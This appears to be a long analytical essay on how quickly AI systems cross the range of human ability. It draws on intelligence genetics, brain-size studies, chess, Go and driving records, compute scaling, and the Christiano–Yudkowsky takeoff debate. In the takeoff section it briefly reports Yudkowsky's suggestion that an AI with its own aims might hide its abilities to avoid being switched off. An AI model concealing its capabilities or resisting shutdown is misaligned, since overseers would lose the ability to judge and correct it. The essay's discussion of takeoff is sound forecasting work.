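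Later studies included far more people and concentrated on mutations likely to do damage. Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, studied 76,783 adults without schizophrenia. Those with damaging mutations in genes that tolerate damage poorly had lower general cognitive ability. van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, studied 438,285 people and identified 26 genes in which rare damaging mutations affect reasoning scores. The mutations were associated with lower scores in all 26. Such mutations typically lower scores by 0.25 to 1 standard deviation, or about 4 to 15 IQ points, while common variants usually shift them by less than 0.1.

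This is what we would expect from broken parts, but they are rare. The researchers found between 19 and 219 carriers for each of the 26 genes. *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of the genome explain only about 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance.

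Malawsky and colleagues also followed 6,495 British children. At age four, the most damaging class of rare mutations was associated with IQ 3.9 times as strongly near the bottom of the range (the 5th percentile) as near the top (the 95th). By age sixteen, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between the two ends. Inherited mutations explained 3.5 times as much of the variation in IQ as new ones, as we would expect if harmful mutations accumulate over generations.

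Most of the known genetic influence comes from common variants. *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* reports nearly 4,000 places in the genome where common variants affect cognitive function, each with a small effect. In the largest study so far, with 490,700 people, van den Berg and colleagues found 620 independent signals and estimated that common variants account for 16% of the variation in scores. Studies of twins and siblings attribute 60 to 80% of the variation in general intelligence to genes. Part of this gap comes from noisy measurement in van den Berg's study, where the main test had only 13 or 14 questions and the researchers statistically estimated scores for the many people who never took it.

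So the direct evidence confirms that harmful mutations lower intelligence, but not that they explain most of the human range. Some of the common variants may be mildly harmful mutations that selection hasn't removed yet, while others may be harmless or involve trade-offs, and these studies don't show the proportion of each. Grace's argument could hold either way, because it requires people to differ in how well one design turns out, and poor nutrition or illness could cause such differences as well as mutations can. But if many of the differences are small improvements rather than the absence of damage, Yudkowsky's phrase "engine tweaks" describes them well, and many tweaks together could have a large effect.

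Uneven talents raise another problem. Damage that slowed neurons or weakened connections throughout the brain should make a person worse at nearly everything. But *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that people can be brilliant in several fields and bad at mathematics. Cognitive abilities do correlate strongly across people, but the correlation is weaker at the extremes, and the essay offers no explanation its author finds convincing.

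### Bigger brains

Researchers have measured the relation between brain size and IQ many times. Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) combined 194 independent samples in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Squaring that correlation shows that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ. People whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 3.6 IQ points above average.

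The first study to use brain scans reported 0.51, and estimates have mostly fallen since. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) had the advantage of a large sample drawn from a single study.

| Analysis | People | Correlation of brain volume with intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| First meta-analysis, 2005 | 1,530 | 0.33 |
| Wider search that added patients, 2015 | 6,778 | 0.24 |
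| Later reanalysis of healthy adults only | 1,758 | 0.31 |
| Single UK Biobank sample, 2019 | 18,426 | 0.28 |
| Largest meta-analysis, 2022 | over 26,000 | 0.24 |

Pietschnig and colleagues repeated their calculation under many different choices about which studies to include and how to combine them. The results ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, and three quarters of the reasonable ones were no higher than 0.26, so the relation is real but weak. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* adds that men and women differ substantially in brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence, probably because other features of the brain compensate.

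Moravec's method of estimating computing power from the amount of brain tissue gives nearly the same figure for everyone. These correlations support him to the extent that they show the amount of tissue isn't the main reason some people are more able than others, but we can't tell from them how large the remaining differences are.

### How much people differ in what they achieve

People seem very far apart when we compare their results instead of their brains. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, who found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Some people claim that programmers also differ tenfold, but others dispute this. Everyone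 in these comparisons was good enough to enter the field, so the whole population should differ even more.

AI Impacts took this as evidence that the distance from mediocre to brilliant is many times the distance from nothing to mediocre. But an output ratio of ten doesn't require one mind to be ten times better than another. Shockley himself suggested why, as an ecologist recounts in *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot of papers*. To publish a paper, a researcher has to clear eight hurdles: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, know when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist with the changes that the journal wants. Output is proportional to the product of the chances of clearing each one. Someone who is 50% better than average at all eight will publish

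1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6 times as much.

By the same arithmetic, someone who is a third better at each of the eight hurdles produces ten times as much. Small differences in ability can therefore lead to very large differences in output. But someone who is superb at seven of the hurdles and hopeless at the eighth publishes almost nothing. Similarly, an AI with one serious weakness could achieve very little until its developers fixed that weakness, and then improve suddenly.

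Commenters on the ecologist's essay suggested that early success brings money, students and collaborators, which bring more success. If so, Shockley's ratios partly measure luck and seniority rather than ability. Putnam scores avoid this problem, but the examiners choose questions hard enough to separate the best students, so a zero is weak evidence of how much mathematics a student knows.

Physical abilities are easier to compare because they have natural units. AI Impacts notes that the fastest people run 100 metres about twice as fast as mediocre runners and a mile about four times as fast, though their bodies have nearly the same design. In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler compared roughly the best and worst in a thousand people on many measurable capacities and often found a ratio of only two or three. This fits Shockley's model well. People may differ by modest factors in each basic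 capacity but by very large ones in work that draws on many capacities at once.

### Ability and training

Most of these figures mix what people could learn with what they have learned. *Two explanations for variation in human abilities* separates learning ability from competence, a distinction it credits to the engineer Eric Drexler. We use "intelligent" for both, describing a child who learns quickly or an expert who performs well. Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, would easily beat the essay's author, but he has played for several hours a day since he was five and the author has hardly played at all. The difference in their skill is therefore weak evidence of how much they differ in their ability to learn chess.

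The essay states its view in two testable forms. One is that people with the same background knowledge and motivation learn new tasks at roughly the same rate. The other is that most people could learn nearly everything the most able people can if they really tried, whereas a mouse could never learn chess. In support, the essay quotes the educator Sal Khan on literacy. About 15% of western Europeans could read 400 years ago, and Khan imagines that an educated person of the time would have guessed that 20 or 30% were capable of it, when in fact nearly everyone was.

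Literacy is good evidence that people mistake a lack of schooling for a lack of ability, but it doesn't show that everyone learns at the same speed. AI Impacts had the impression that some pupils need to work ten times harder than others to pass the same classes, though it offered no data.

Learning experiments come closer to a direct test, because the experimenter can count how much practice each learner needs. In the oddity task, the learner sees several objects and must pick the one that differs. In a 1960s experiment, monkeys needed 1,470 trials to learn the task, chimpanzees 1,310, children aged four to six 760, and the fastest group of humans 138. The children needed 710 fewer trials than the monkeys and 622 more than the fastest humans, so the two gaps are about equal. Measured as ratios, the gap between the children and the fastest humans is much larger, because the fastest humans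 learned 5.5 times as quickly as the children, while the children learned only 1.9 times as quickly as the monkeys.

This is strong evidence for a wide human range only if small children count as the bottom of it. A five-year-old's brain is still growing, and she will probably solve the task faster as an adult. Results also depend heavily on the details of the task. Thomas and Frost (1983) describe earlier work with a harder version, in which apes needed 530 to 640 trials and monkeys 940 to 2,060. Those apes needed fewer trials than the children did in the easier experiment, so comparing trial counts across studies makes no sense.

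If practice explains most of the distance between a beginner and Carlsen, an AI that learned as well as a person could cross it in training, without any improvement to its design. Developers might still need decades to build such a system. The essay notes that AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, played about 100 million games, 2,000 times as many as the roughly 50,000 Lee needed to reach the same level.

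### Alexander's attempts at reconciliation

Scott Alexander found Yudkowsky's picture convincing until he saw Grace's records of chess and Go programs taking decades to cross the human range. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he looked for an explanation that would keep what seemed sensible in the picture and also fit the records.

He first considered mutation load, but thought it left too much unexplained. It might account for the differences between people, but the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. Grace's point that differences between brains don't measure engineering effort is a partial reply. It means that a program could take longer to cross the smaller gap, but not that we should expect it to.

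Alexander's next idea was that our brains are built for other things. To catch a ball, the brain does something like solving difficult equations in milliseconds, yet most people can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. He imagined a girl whose parents have locked her $5,000 gaming computer so that it only plays *Minecraft*, a game in which players build things from blocks. When she needs a calculator, she builds one inside the game, and it manages a couple of operations a second. Bad chess players might be using their brains in this way, while grandmasters have found a way to use more of their brains' power. The range from bad to excellent chess would then be wide because bad players use hardly any of that power, and a chess program could start beating them long before it came near the full power of a brain.

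This explains chess and arithmetic quite well, but Alexander saw driving as a counterexample. Brains evolved to recognise objects and move around them, so even poor drivers should be using those evolved abilities. Yet his impression in 2017 was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time at a level between the worst human drivers and the best.

Alexander then considered that a machine's abilities within a single task may be uneven. A self-driving car never gets lost and reacts in a split second, but it copes badly with ice or an animal in the road. It might be far above humans at some parts of driving and far below them at others, and its average might happen to fall in the human range. Alexander agreed that this happens but was surprised that the average would fall there so often. One of his readers suggested a good reason, which is that people only hold contests between humans and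 machines where both have a chance. Nobody organises contests in compiling spreadsheets or charming voters. If the reader is right, the tasks with long crossings are partly the ones that people found interesting enough to record.

Alexander's last explanation requires giving up Yudkowsky's picture. Perhaps humans are so far beyond other animals that even a damaged human brain is far more capable than a chimpanzee's. He illustrated this with an invented "zoological IQ", on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Suppose an AI project takes five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee's level and keeps gaining four points a year. It then needs another 7.5 years to reach the village idiot and 37.5 more, three quarters of the project's total time, to get from there to Einstein.

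Alexander looked for support in brain size. In a sample of 46 men, brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He judged that the largest and smallest human brains differ by about as much as the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. On his own figures the human difference is somewhat smaller, 450 against at least 550. A more serious problem is that brain size correlates only weakly with IQ. The largest and smallest brains in a group of 46 are usually a little over four standard deviations apart, and each standard deviation predicts 3.6 IQ points, so the predicted difference is about 15 points, far less than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein. Alexander thought brain size would understate the real variation, because he expected most harmful mutations to make brains less efficient without shrinking them. But in that case we can't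 use brain size to estimate how much larger the real variation is.

He used whales to make a vast range seem less absurd. By his account, two subspecies of blue whale, one from the Indian Ocean and one from the Atlantic, differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do. Whales became giants within a couple of million years once they had an environment that favored large size and a body plan that could grow. Human intelligence might be a similar case. He also mentioned the physicist Stephen Hsu's calculation that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people a hundred standard deviations above average in intelligence. Hsu's figure assumes that the benefits of many genes keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed, which nobody has tested.

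Alexander thought AI would cross this vast range slowly if its progress was linear. But he also argued that if evolution produced such an enormous range in so short a time, intelligence must be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, so AI might cross it quickly. He compared intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but which its makers could then enlarge by adding more hydrogen.

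On his invented scale, if ability doubles every five years instead of growing by four points a year, an AI goes from mouse to chimpanzee in five years, reaches the village idiot about 6.6 years later, and reaches Einstein ten years after that. The distance from village idiot to Einstein is the same in both cases, but the AI crosses it in about a quarter of the time it would take at four points a year.

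Alexander admitted that easy scaling didn't match AI progress as he knew it in 2017, when improving a chess engine or a self-driving car took a lot of work. The step from chimpanzee to human may also have owed more to culture than to bigger brains, as Hanson argued. AI Impacts suggested that if people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, that would be a sign that scaling works. The brain-size studies are a rough substitute for that test. They seem to show that extra brain tissue adds little intelligence, but the brains in Alexander's sample cover only about half a doubling in volume. A predicted gain of 15 points over that range would be about 30 points per doubling, if larger brains cause higher scores and the trend continues. Human brains are about two doublings larger than those of chimpanzees, and AI developers can enlarge their systems by many more doublings.

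## 1950s to 2026: how long machines took in games, image recognition and driving

For some tasks, we have records of how many years engineers needed to take a machine from one human level to another, which we can't learn from comparing human brains. Chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better people, from beginners up to the world champion Garry Kasparov, and backgammon programs spent about two, as Grace noted in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). AI Impacts later dated more of these crossings, measuring each from the first machine to reach a lower human level to the first to reach a higher one.

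| Task | Lower level | Upper level | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, Elo about 800 (1957) | Above the highest human rating on record, 2882 (2006) | 49 years |
| Draughts | Able to beat novices (about 1956, at the latest 1961) | About level with the world champion (1994) | 33 to 38 years |
| Go | Beginner, at the bottom of the ranking scale (before 1987) | Better than the top-ranked player (2017) | Over 30 years |
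| StarCraft | Someone who has just learned the game (1998) | Strong professional, but not the best (2018) | About 20 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person, 19% errors (2012) | Trained person, 5.1% errors (2015) | 3 years |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below an eye specialist (1996) | Level with eye specialists (2016) | 20 years |

### How firm the dates are

The evidence for the lower levels is weak. The chess date comes from a graph by Moravec that gives no source, as *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) acknowledges. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) relies on a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television in 1956. Nobody recorded how well it played that day, but by 1962 it had beaten a man who later became champion of Connecticut. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*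 (Grace, 2020) uses a Go programmer's informed guesses, because early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. Its two dates also come from different games, the original StarCraft for the early programs and StarCraft II for the later one. Even if the start dates are off by a few years, all these crossings still took decades.

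The upper levels are harder to date, because "as good as the best human" can mean several things. Chess took 40 years if the crossing ended when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. AI Impacts preferred 2006, when the program Rybka reached a rating of 2902, because one match doesn't show which player is stronger overall. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley before he withdrew with cancer, and it never beat him. The Go date is firmer, because DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a version from that October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

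StarCraft programs had not yet crossed the full range of human skill when Korzekwa's analysis ended. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won 5–0 against a professional ranked about 13th that year. By late 2019 it could beat 99.8% of human players, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019), but between 50 and 100 people could still beat it, according to HotHardware's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster*. An expert quoted by Garisto (2019) thought it was "not yet even close" to a world champion.

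The short crossing in the table also has the least ambitious upper level. In the ImageNet test, a person or program sees a photograph and makes five guesses at its category. Five people from AI Impacts' circle tried it and got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. A program first beat that median in 2012, with 84.7% right. In 2015 another got 95.5% right, more than the 94.9% of a person who had practised on a few hundred images. But someone who has practised on only a few hundred chess positions is still a beginner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) points out that labelling these images isn't a popular activity, so nobody knows how well a gifted person could do after years of practice.

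The first program to diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina, was already close to a specialist, so the record covers only the top of the human range. Eye specialists on average catch 82% of diseased eyes (sensitivity) and correctly clear 95% of healthy ones (specificity). The first program, in 1996, scored 88.4% and 83.5%, so it caught more disease but raised more false alarms. Google's program of 2016 scored 97.5% and 93.4%. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson (2018) calls this interval "around ten years", though the dates are twenty years apart.

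Chess programs also spent a long time near the top. The best were rated about 2000 in 1980, well above the average player's 1500. They had gained their first 1,200 points in 23 years, and took 26 more to gain the last 900. Limit hold'em, a form of poker, fits the same pattern. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that followed AI Impacts' template, dates the first program of better than average strength to 1997 and the first unbeatable one to 2015. Yudkowsky's diagram would instead lead us to expect a quick step from competent player to champion.

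### What took the time in chess and Go

Programmers lost some of the time trying to make early chess programs imitate how people think about the game, which didn't work well. According to Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, it was not until the late 1970s that a program called Chess 4.5 showed that raw speed might be more fruitful.

But even raw speed improves these programs slowly, because the number of positions to check multiplies with each move they look ahead. They search through the possible moves and replies, then estimate who is winning in each position they reach. If each side always has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million. Good programs skip many of these sequences, so in practice looking one move further takes about six times the computation. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress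 in Six Domains*, reports an experiment from the 1970s in which versions of the chess machine Belle played each other. Between ratings of 1400 and 2000, looking one move further added about 200 Elo points.

The human range in chess, from 800 to 2882, is 2,082 points wide. At 200 points for each extra move, a program has to look about ten moves further ahead to cross it, which takes

6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million

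times the computation. That is probably too low for hardware alone, because in the Belle experiment the extra moves added less above a rating of 2000.

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found much the same relation in the historical record. They collected the ratings and computing power of 31 chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Computing power grew about a hundred-million-fold over the period, and each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points. In an average year, programs used 38% more computing power, or 0.14 orders of magnitude, and

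0.14 × 242 ≈ 34 points,

out of an average yearly gain of 37.6. For Go, they found 246 points for each tenfold increase.

On this evidence, chess programs crossed the human range slowly because their strength rose linearly while the computation they used rose exponentially. They had no special difficulty at human level, gaining rating points at a fairly steady rate before and after it. The best program of 2021 was rated 3547, 665 points above the highest human rating.

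It is harder to say how much of the gain came from hardware. Thompson and colleagues report that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% of the variation in Go, and they attribute the remaining 12% in chess to things like better algorithms. This probably overstates hardware's share. Algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, so ratings would have risen in step with computing power even if algorithms had caused much of the gain. Thompson and colleagues answer that people in these fields have shown by experiment that more computing power improves results, but this doesn't establish that hardware's share is 88%.

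Grace estimated what a doubling of hardware adds, multiplied by the number of doublings, and credited the rest of the progress to software. She found that hardware accounted for roughly half the gain in both games, though she called the chess estimates very noisy. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) adds that she considered her software figures optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems on which progress is fast.

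The cleanest way to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of faster hardware is to run a new program on an old computer. Hippke simulated this in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) by limiting how many positions a modern version of the program Stockfish could examine. At the speed of a 1994 desktop processor, Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating. Deep Blue had needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips in 1997. Hippke estimated that better algorithms were worth up to ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude. The experiment didn't reproduce the small memory of a 1994 machine, which would have made the program weaker.

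Hippke's *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reversed the test. Between 2013 and 2021, the processor that a hobbyist could afford became about eight times faster, but the 2013 version of Stockfish needed 32 times more computation to match the 2021 version. Hardware accounted for 30% to 50% of the improvement, depending on which rating list is used to measure it, and algorithms accounted for the rest.

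The answers differ partly because hardware and software gains aren't independent. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), Paul Christiano distinguished software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because it was written for bigger machines. Hippke's results suggest some of the second kind, since the modern program's advantage shrank on the slowest computers.

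This matters for the self-improvement claim, which is about progress on a fixed stock of chips. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year by Grace's count. If half of that came from software, programmers whose computers never got faster would have gained 25 points a year and taken about 83 years to cross the human range. Even 83 years is optimistic, because good algorithms can do little on the computers of 1957. AI researchers that worked much faster than people could shorten that time, but they would still lack the gains that came from hardware.

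### AlphaZero

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero crossed the human range in chess within hours. It started with the rules and made random moves. Its neural network took a position, suggested promising moves and estimated who would win. A search procedure used those suggestions to look ahead and pick a move. AlphaZero played against itself, and training adjusted the network to match more closely the moves the search had picked and the eventual winner, which improved the search in later games.

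AlphaZero reached superhuman strength in chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). DeepMind (2018) later reported that it overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training, and the leading shogi program after two. Stockfish was several hundred rating points stronger than any human, so AlphaZero must have gone from beginner to world-champion level at chess in less than four hours.

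Those hours involved a lot of computation. VentureBeat reports that 5,000 of Google's specialised AI chips generated the games while 16 newer ones trained the network. Four hours on 5,000 chips is 20,000 chip-hours, so one chip would have needed more than two years. The full training runs took nine hours for chess, about twelve for shogi and thirteen days for Go. The Go run would have taken one chip about 178 years.

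People who think the human range is narrow can cite AlphaZero. One design went from random play to beyond the best humans and needed no new idea at the level of a club player. The same design worked for three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) calls AlphaZero the first program to be both general and strong, whereas earlier chess and shogi programs had needed methods specific to each game.

People who think the range is wide can cite the sixty years before AlphaZero. Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, and AlphaZero arrived eleven years after that. Its search method descends from one that transformed computer Go in 2006, and its training depended on chips that didn't exist a few years earlier. One respondent to Christiano argued that the great jump in Go came mainly from hardware that made neural networks practical, since the algorithms were fairly old.

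Both readings are correct, because one is about training time and the other about development time. Any system that learns from scratch and ends up superhuman must pass through every human level during training, so if training takes nine hours, it will pass through them in less than nine hours, however wide the range is. The result is therefore weak evidence about how long it takes to find such a design.

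In chess, the first program design to reach the bottom of the human range was far too weak to pass the top, so people had decades of warning. The crossing was closer to sudden in Go, although programs had been climbing through the amateur ranks for decades. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a program to beat the best human player. AlphaGo became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap in 2015, and it beat the best player in the world less than two years later.

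AlphaZero's margin over Stockfish is also smaller than its reputation suggests. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost six and drew the other 839. That is a score of 57.45%, which corresponds to a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.5745 / 0.4255) ≈ 52 Elo points,

or about one year of progress at the rate chess programs had kept up for decades. In chess, the new method's achievement was to reach in hours roughly the level that people had reached by decades of work on conventional programs.

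Fast training does not always enable a system to surpass the best humans. AlphaStar learned from a database of human games and then trained for 44 days, which gave it about 200 years of play, but it still lost to the best players.

### Driving

A game has fixed rules, and a program that loses can play again. Outside games, a system that performs well in tests may need years of further work before people can rely on it. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes software that could match eye specialists but, in clinics in Thailand, rejected between 8% and 39% of the photographs as too poor to judge, partly because of bad lighting.

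In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of the way from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. In 2004 the American defence research agency DARPA offered a prize for a driverless run of more than 140 miles through the desert, and the best vehicle covered about seven miles. A year later five vehicles finished a similar course. Google began its self-driving project in 2009. The project grew into the company Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

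By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. By June 2026 its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The same article reports that California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November, after several drove into a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which says nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one for a problem it couldn't yet fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

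So measured by injury crashes, the cars are already much better than the ordinary driver, about thirty years after the trip to San Diego. Yet hardly any licensed driver would try to get around a police roadblock. The cars' abilities are still as uneven as Alexander suspected in 2017, so where they fall in the human range depends on which part of driving we measure.

Engineers spent much of the time between the early demonstrations of self-driving cars and a public service on rare situations. To see why these take so long, suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets each of ten common kinds of trouble once every 1,000 miles and each of 1,000 rare kinds once every million miles. A car that can handle none of them fails about every 91 miles. Once engineers have solved the ten common kinds, it fails every 1,000 miles, an elevenfold improvement. Another tenfold improvement requires solving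 900 of the rare kinds, and a test car drives a million miles, on average, before it meets any particular one. The first improvement may take a few months and the second many years, though each cuts the failure rate by about the same factor.

Rare failures are also slow to measure. American drivers are involved in roughly 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. For a fleet with the same death rate, the probability of driving N miles without a death is e^(−1.1 × N/100,000,000). This falls below 5% after about 270 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive at least that far without a death to provide good evidence that it was safer. Waymo's cars had driven about that far by the middle of 2026, seventeen years after the project began. More computing power can speed up simulated driving, but it can't make unusual events happen more often on real roads.

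People avoid most of this work because they bring general knowledge to the road. A new driver who has never seen a particular kind of roadblock still understands what the police want. If a more general AI understood the world this way, its developers wouldn't need to collect thousands of separate examples, and driving might be a poor guide to how long it would take to cross the range of intelligence. The roadblock incident suggests that the cars of 2026 don't reliably have that understanding.

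### Handling objects

Hand-eye coordination was one of the peaks in Moravec's landscape, and in 2015 robots were still very poor at it. At an Amazon contest that year, robots had to take ordinary products off a shelf. The best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed on 16% of its attempts, while a person can do a harder version of the job at about 400 items an hour with hardly any mistakes. At a DARPA contest for disaster robots the same summer, several machines fell over while trying to open a door or turn a valve.

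Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate. The two tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a fall in failures from 16% to 4% in eleven years would mean the failure rate halved twice. At a 4% failure rate, a robot that packs 1,000 parts in a shift still makes 40 mistakes that someone has to correct.

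The larger change is that more of the skill now carries over to new tasks. The robots of 2015 ran software that engineers had written for one contest. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated humanoid and set them ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. An ordinary adult could do far better with their own body, but no general-purpose model in 2015 could have attempted the tasks. AI Impacts has no crossing time for dexterity, and one would be hard to estimate because machines have not clearly reached even the lower end of the human range across everyday tasks.

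### Which tasks people chose to measure

The crossings in this record may be long partly because of the choice of tasks. Alexander's reader pointed out that people mostly hold contests that either side could win. A respondent to Christiano similarly complained that researchers like to study chess because it has a long and steady history. A long history of competition between people and programs implies slow progress, so choosing tasks with such a history favors slow crossings. Machines passed humans at arithmetic so fast that nobody kept ratings. Grace also mentions narrow perceptual tasks and easy board games as cases where the crossing took years rather than decades.

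The table is also biased in the opposite direction, toward short development times. Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress is fast, and that abilities with a clear measure may improve faster than vague ones because developers can aim at the measure. The table also leaves out tasks that machines still can't do at a beginner's level, and some of those crossings may turn out to be the longest. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so an average of the six development times would mean very little.

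The chess record counts against the argument that, because human brains are so alike, a machine able to match one person should soon match any other. Beginners and champions have similar brains, but machines that could match a beginner did not soon match the champion. Even if chess isn't typical, one clear exception shows that the similarity of brains doesn't guarantee a quick crossing.

Someone who accepts this can still object that a chess program was never at a human level in the sense Yudkowsky meant, because it beat beginners without using any of the abilities that let a beginner learn chess. Yudkowsky himself had allowed for such cases when he wrote about machines that work nothing like the brain. Grace agreed that chess, Go, poker and backgammon are similar enough that they could all be exceptions, but she saw no clear reason why a more general method should progress faster. If general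 ability is a combination of many narrow skills, and each passes through the human range gradually and at a different time, the combination shouldn't improve much faster than the individual skills. Language models, which developers have compared with people on many tasks since 2022, are a more direct test of this than any board game.

She also gave a reason why general AI might be faster, which depends on how much each system gains from extra hardware. Doubling the hardware of a chess program adds 30 to 60 Elo points. For people, she started from a correlation of about one third between brain size and intelligence. A doubling of brain size is about seven standard deviations, so it would predict a gain of roughly two standard deviations in intelligence, which she put at about 300 Elo points. The human range in chess is then

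2,082 / 300 ≈ 7 doublings

for something that scales like a brain, and between 35 and 69 doublings for a chess program. With one doubling a year, the first would cross it in seven years and the second in 35 to 69.

The figure of 300 is shaky because it assumes that a weak correlation among adults continues far beyond the size of any human brain, and Grace herself called the estimate that converts intelligence into chess points unjustified. The rate of hardware growth is better established, and it has changed a great deal since the chess programs' climb. At 242 points for each tenfold increase in hardware, crossing the human range in chess takes 8.6 orders of magnitude. That is about 61 years of growth at the 38% a year that chess programs averaged. The computation used to train the largest AI models has been growing about fivefold a year, a rate that would cover the same increase in about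 twelve years.

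## 2018 to 2023: estimating the crossing from computing power

The twelve-year figure for chess comes from dividing a distance, measured in computation, by the speed at which developers add computation. Between 2018 and 2023, forecasters began to apply the same method to general AI. Nobody can measure how far one brain design is from another, but people can at least guess how much more computation it takes to train the stronger of two AI systems, then use chip prices and budgets to turn that guess into years. Forecasters came to this method through a disagreement about economic growth.

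### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

In *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in a way that can be checked against economic statistics. World output must double over a complete four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period, and an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year doubling. World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff is very fast by today's standards.

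He had two main reasons to expect it. A worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine, so somebody usually builds the worse version first. And a somewhat worse AGI would be worth nearly as much as a real one, so companies would put it to work and the economy would grow faster. He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement, expecting AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it. He thought the history of technology mostly supported him, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

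Yudkowsky replied that progress can be smooth on some measure and still take everyone by surprise. Scott Alexander's summary of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, illustrates this with an invented AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Researchers publish a minor paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, but at the same growth rate it transforms society in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

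Yudkowsky also doubted that useful weaker systems would affect world output much. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads long after the cars worked, and an AI with aims of its own might hide its abilities to avoid being switched off. These are good reasons to distrust output as a measure of what AI can do, but they don't show that the abilities themselves would jump. His argument for a jump was that some inventions don't work until they cross a threshold. The Wright brothers, for example, didn't build the first aeroplane that could fly just by adding wingspan to earlier ones that couldn't.

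Alexander also tried to turn the comparison with chimpanzees into a date. Animals have been evolving for roughly 500 million years since the Cambrian period, and the step from chimpanzee-like ancestors to humans took about 7 million of them. If AI research, which is about 70 years old, kept to the same proportions, the step from chimpanzee level to human level would take

70 × 7 / 500 ≈ 1 year.

A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double the world economy, so this would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Alexander called the comparison forced, and nothing suggests that AI research follows the same proportions as evolution.

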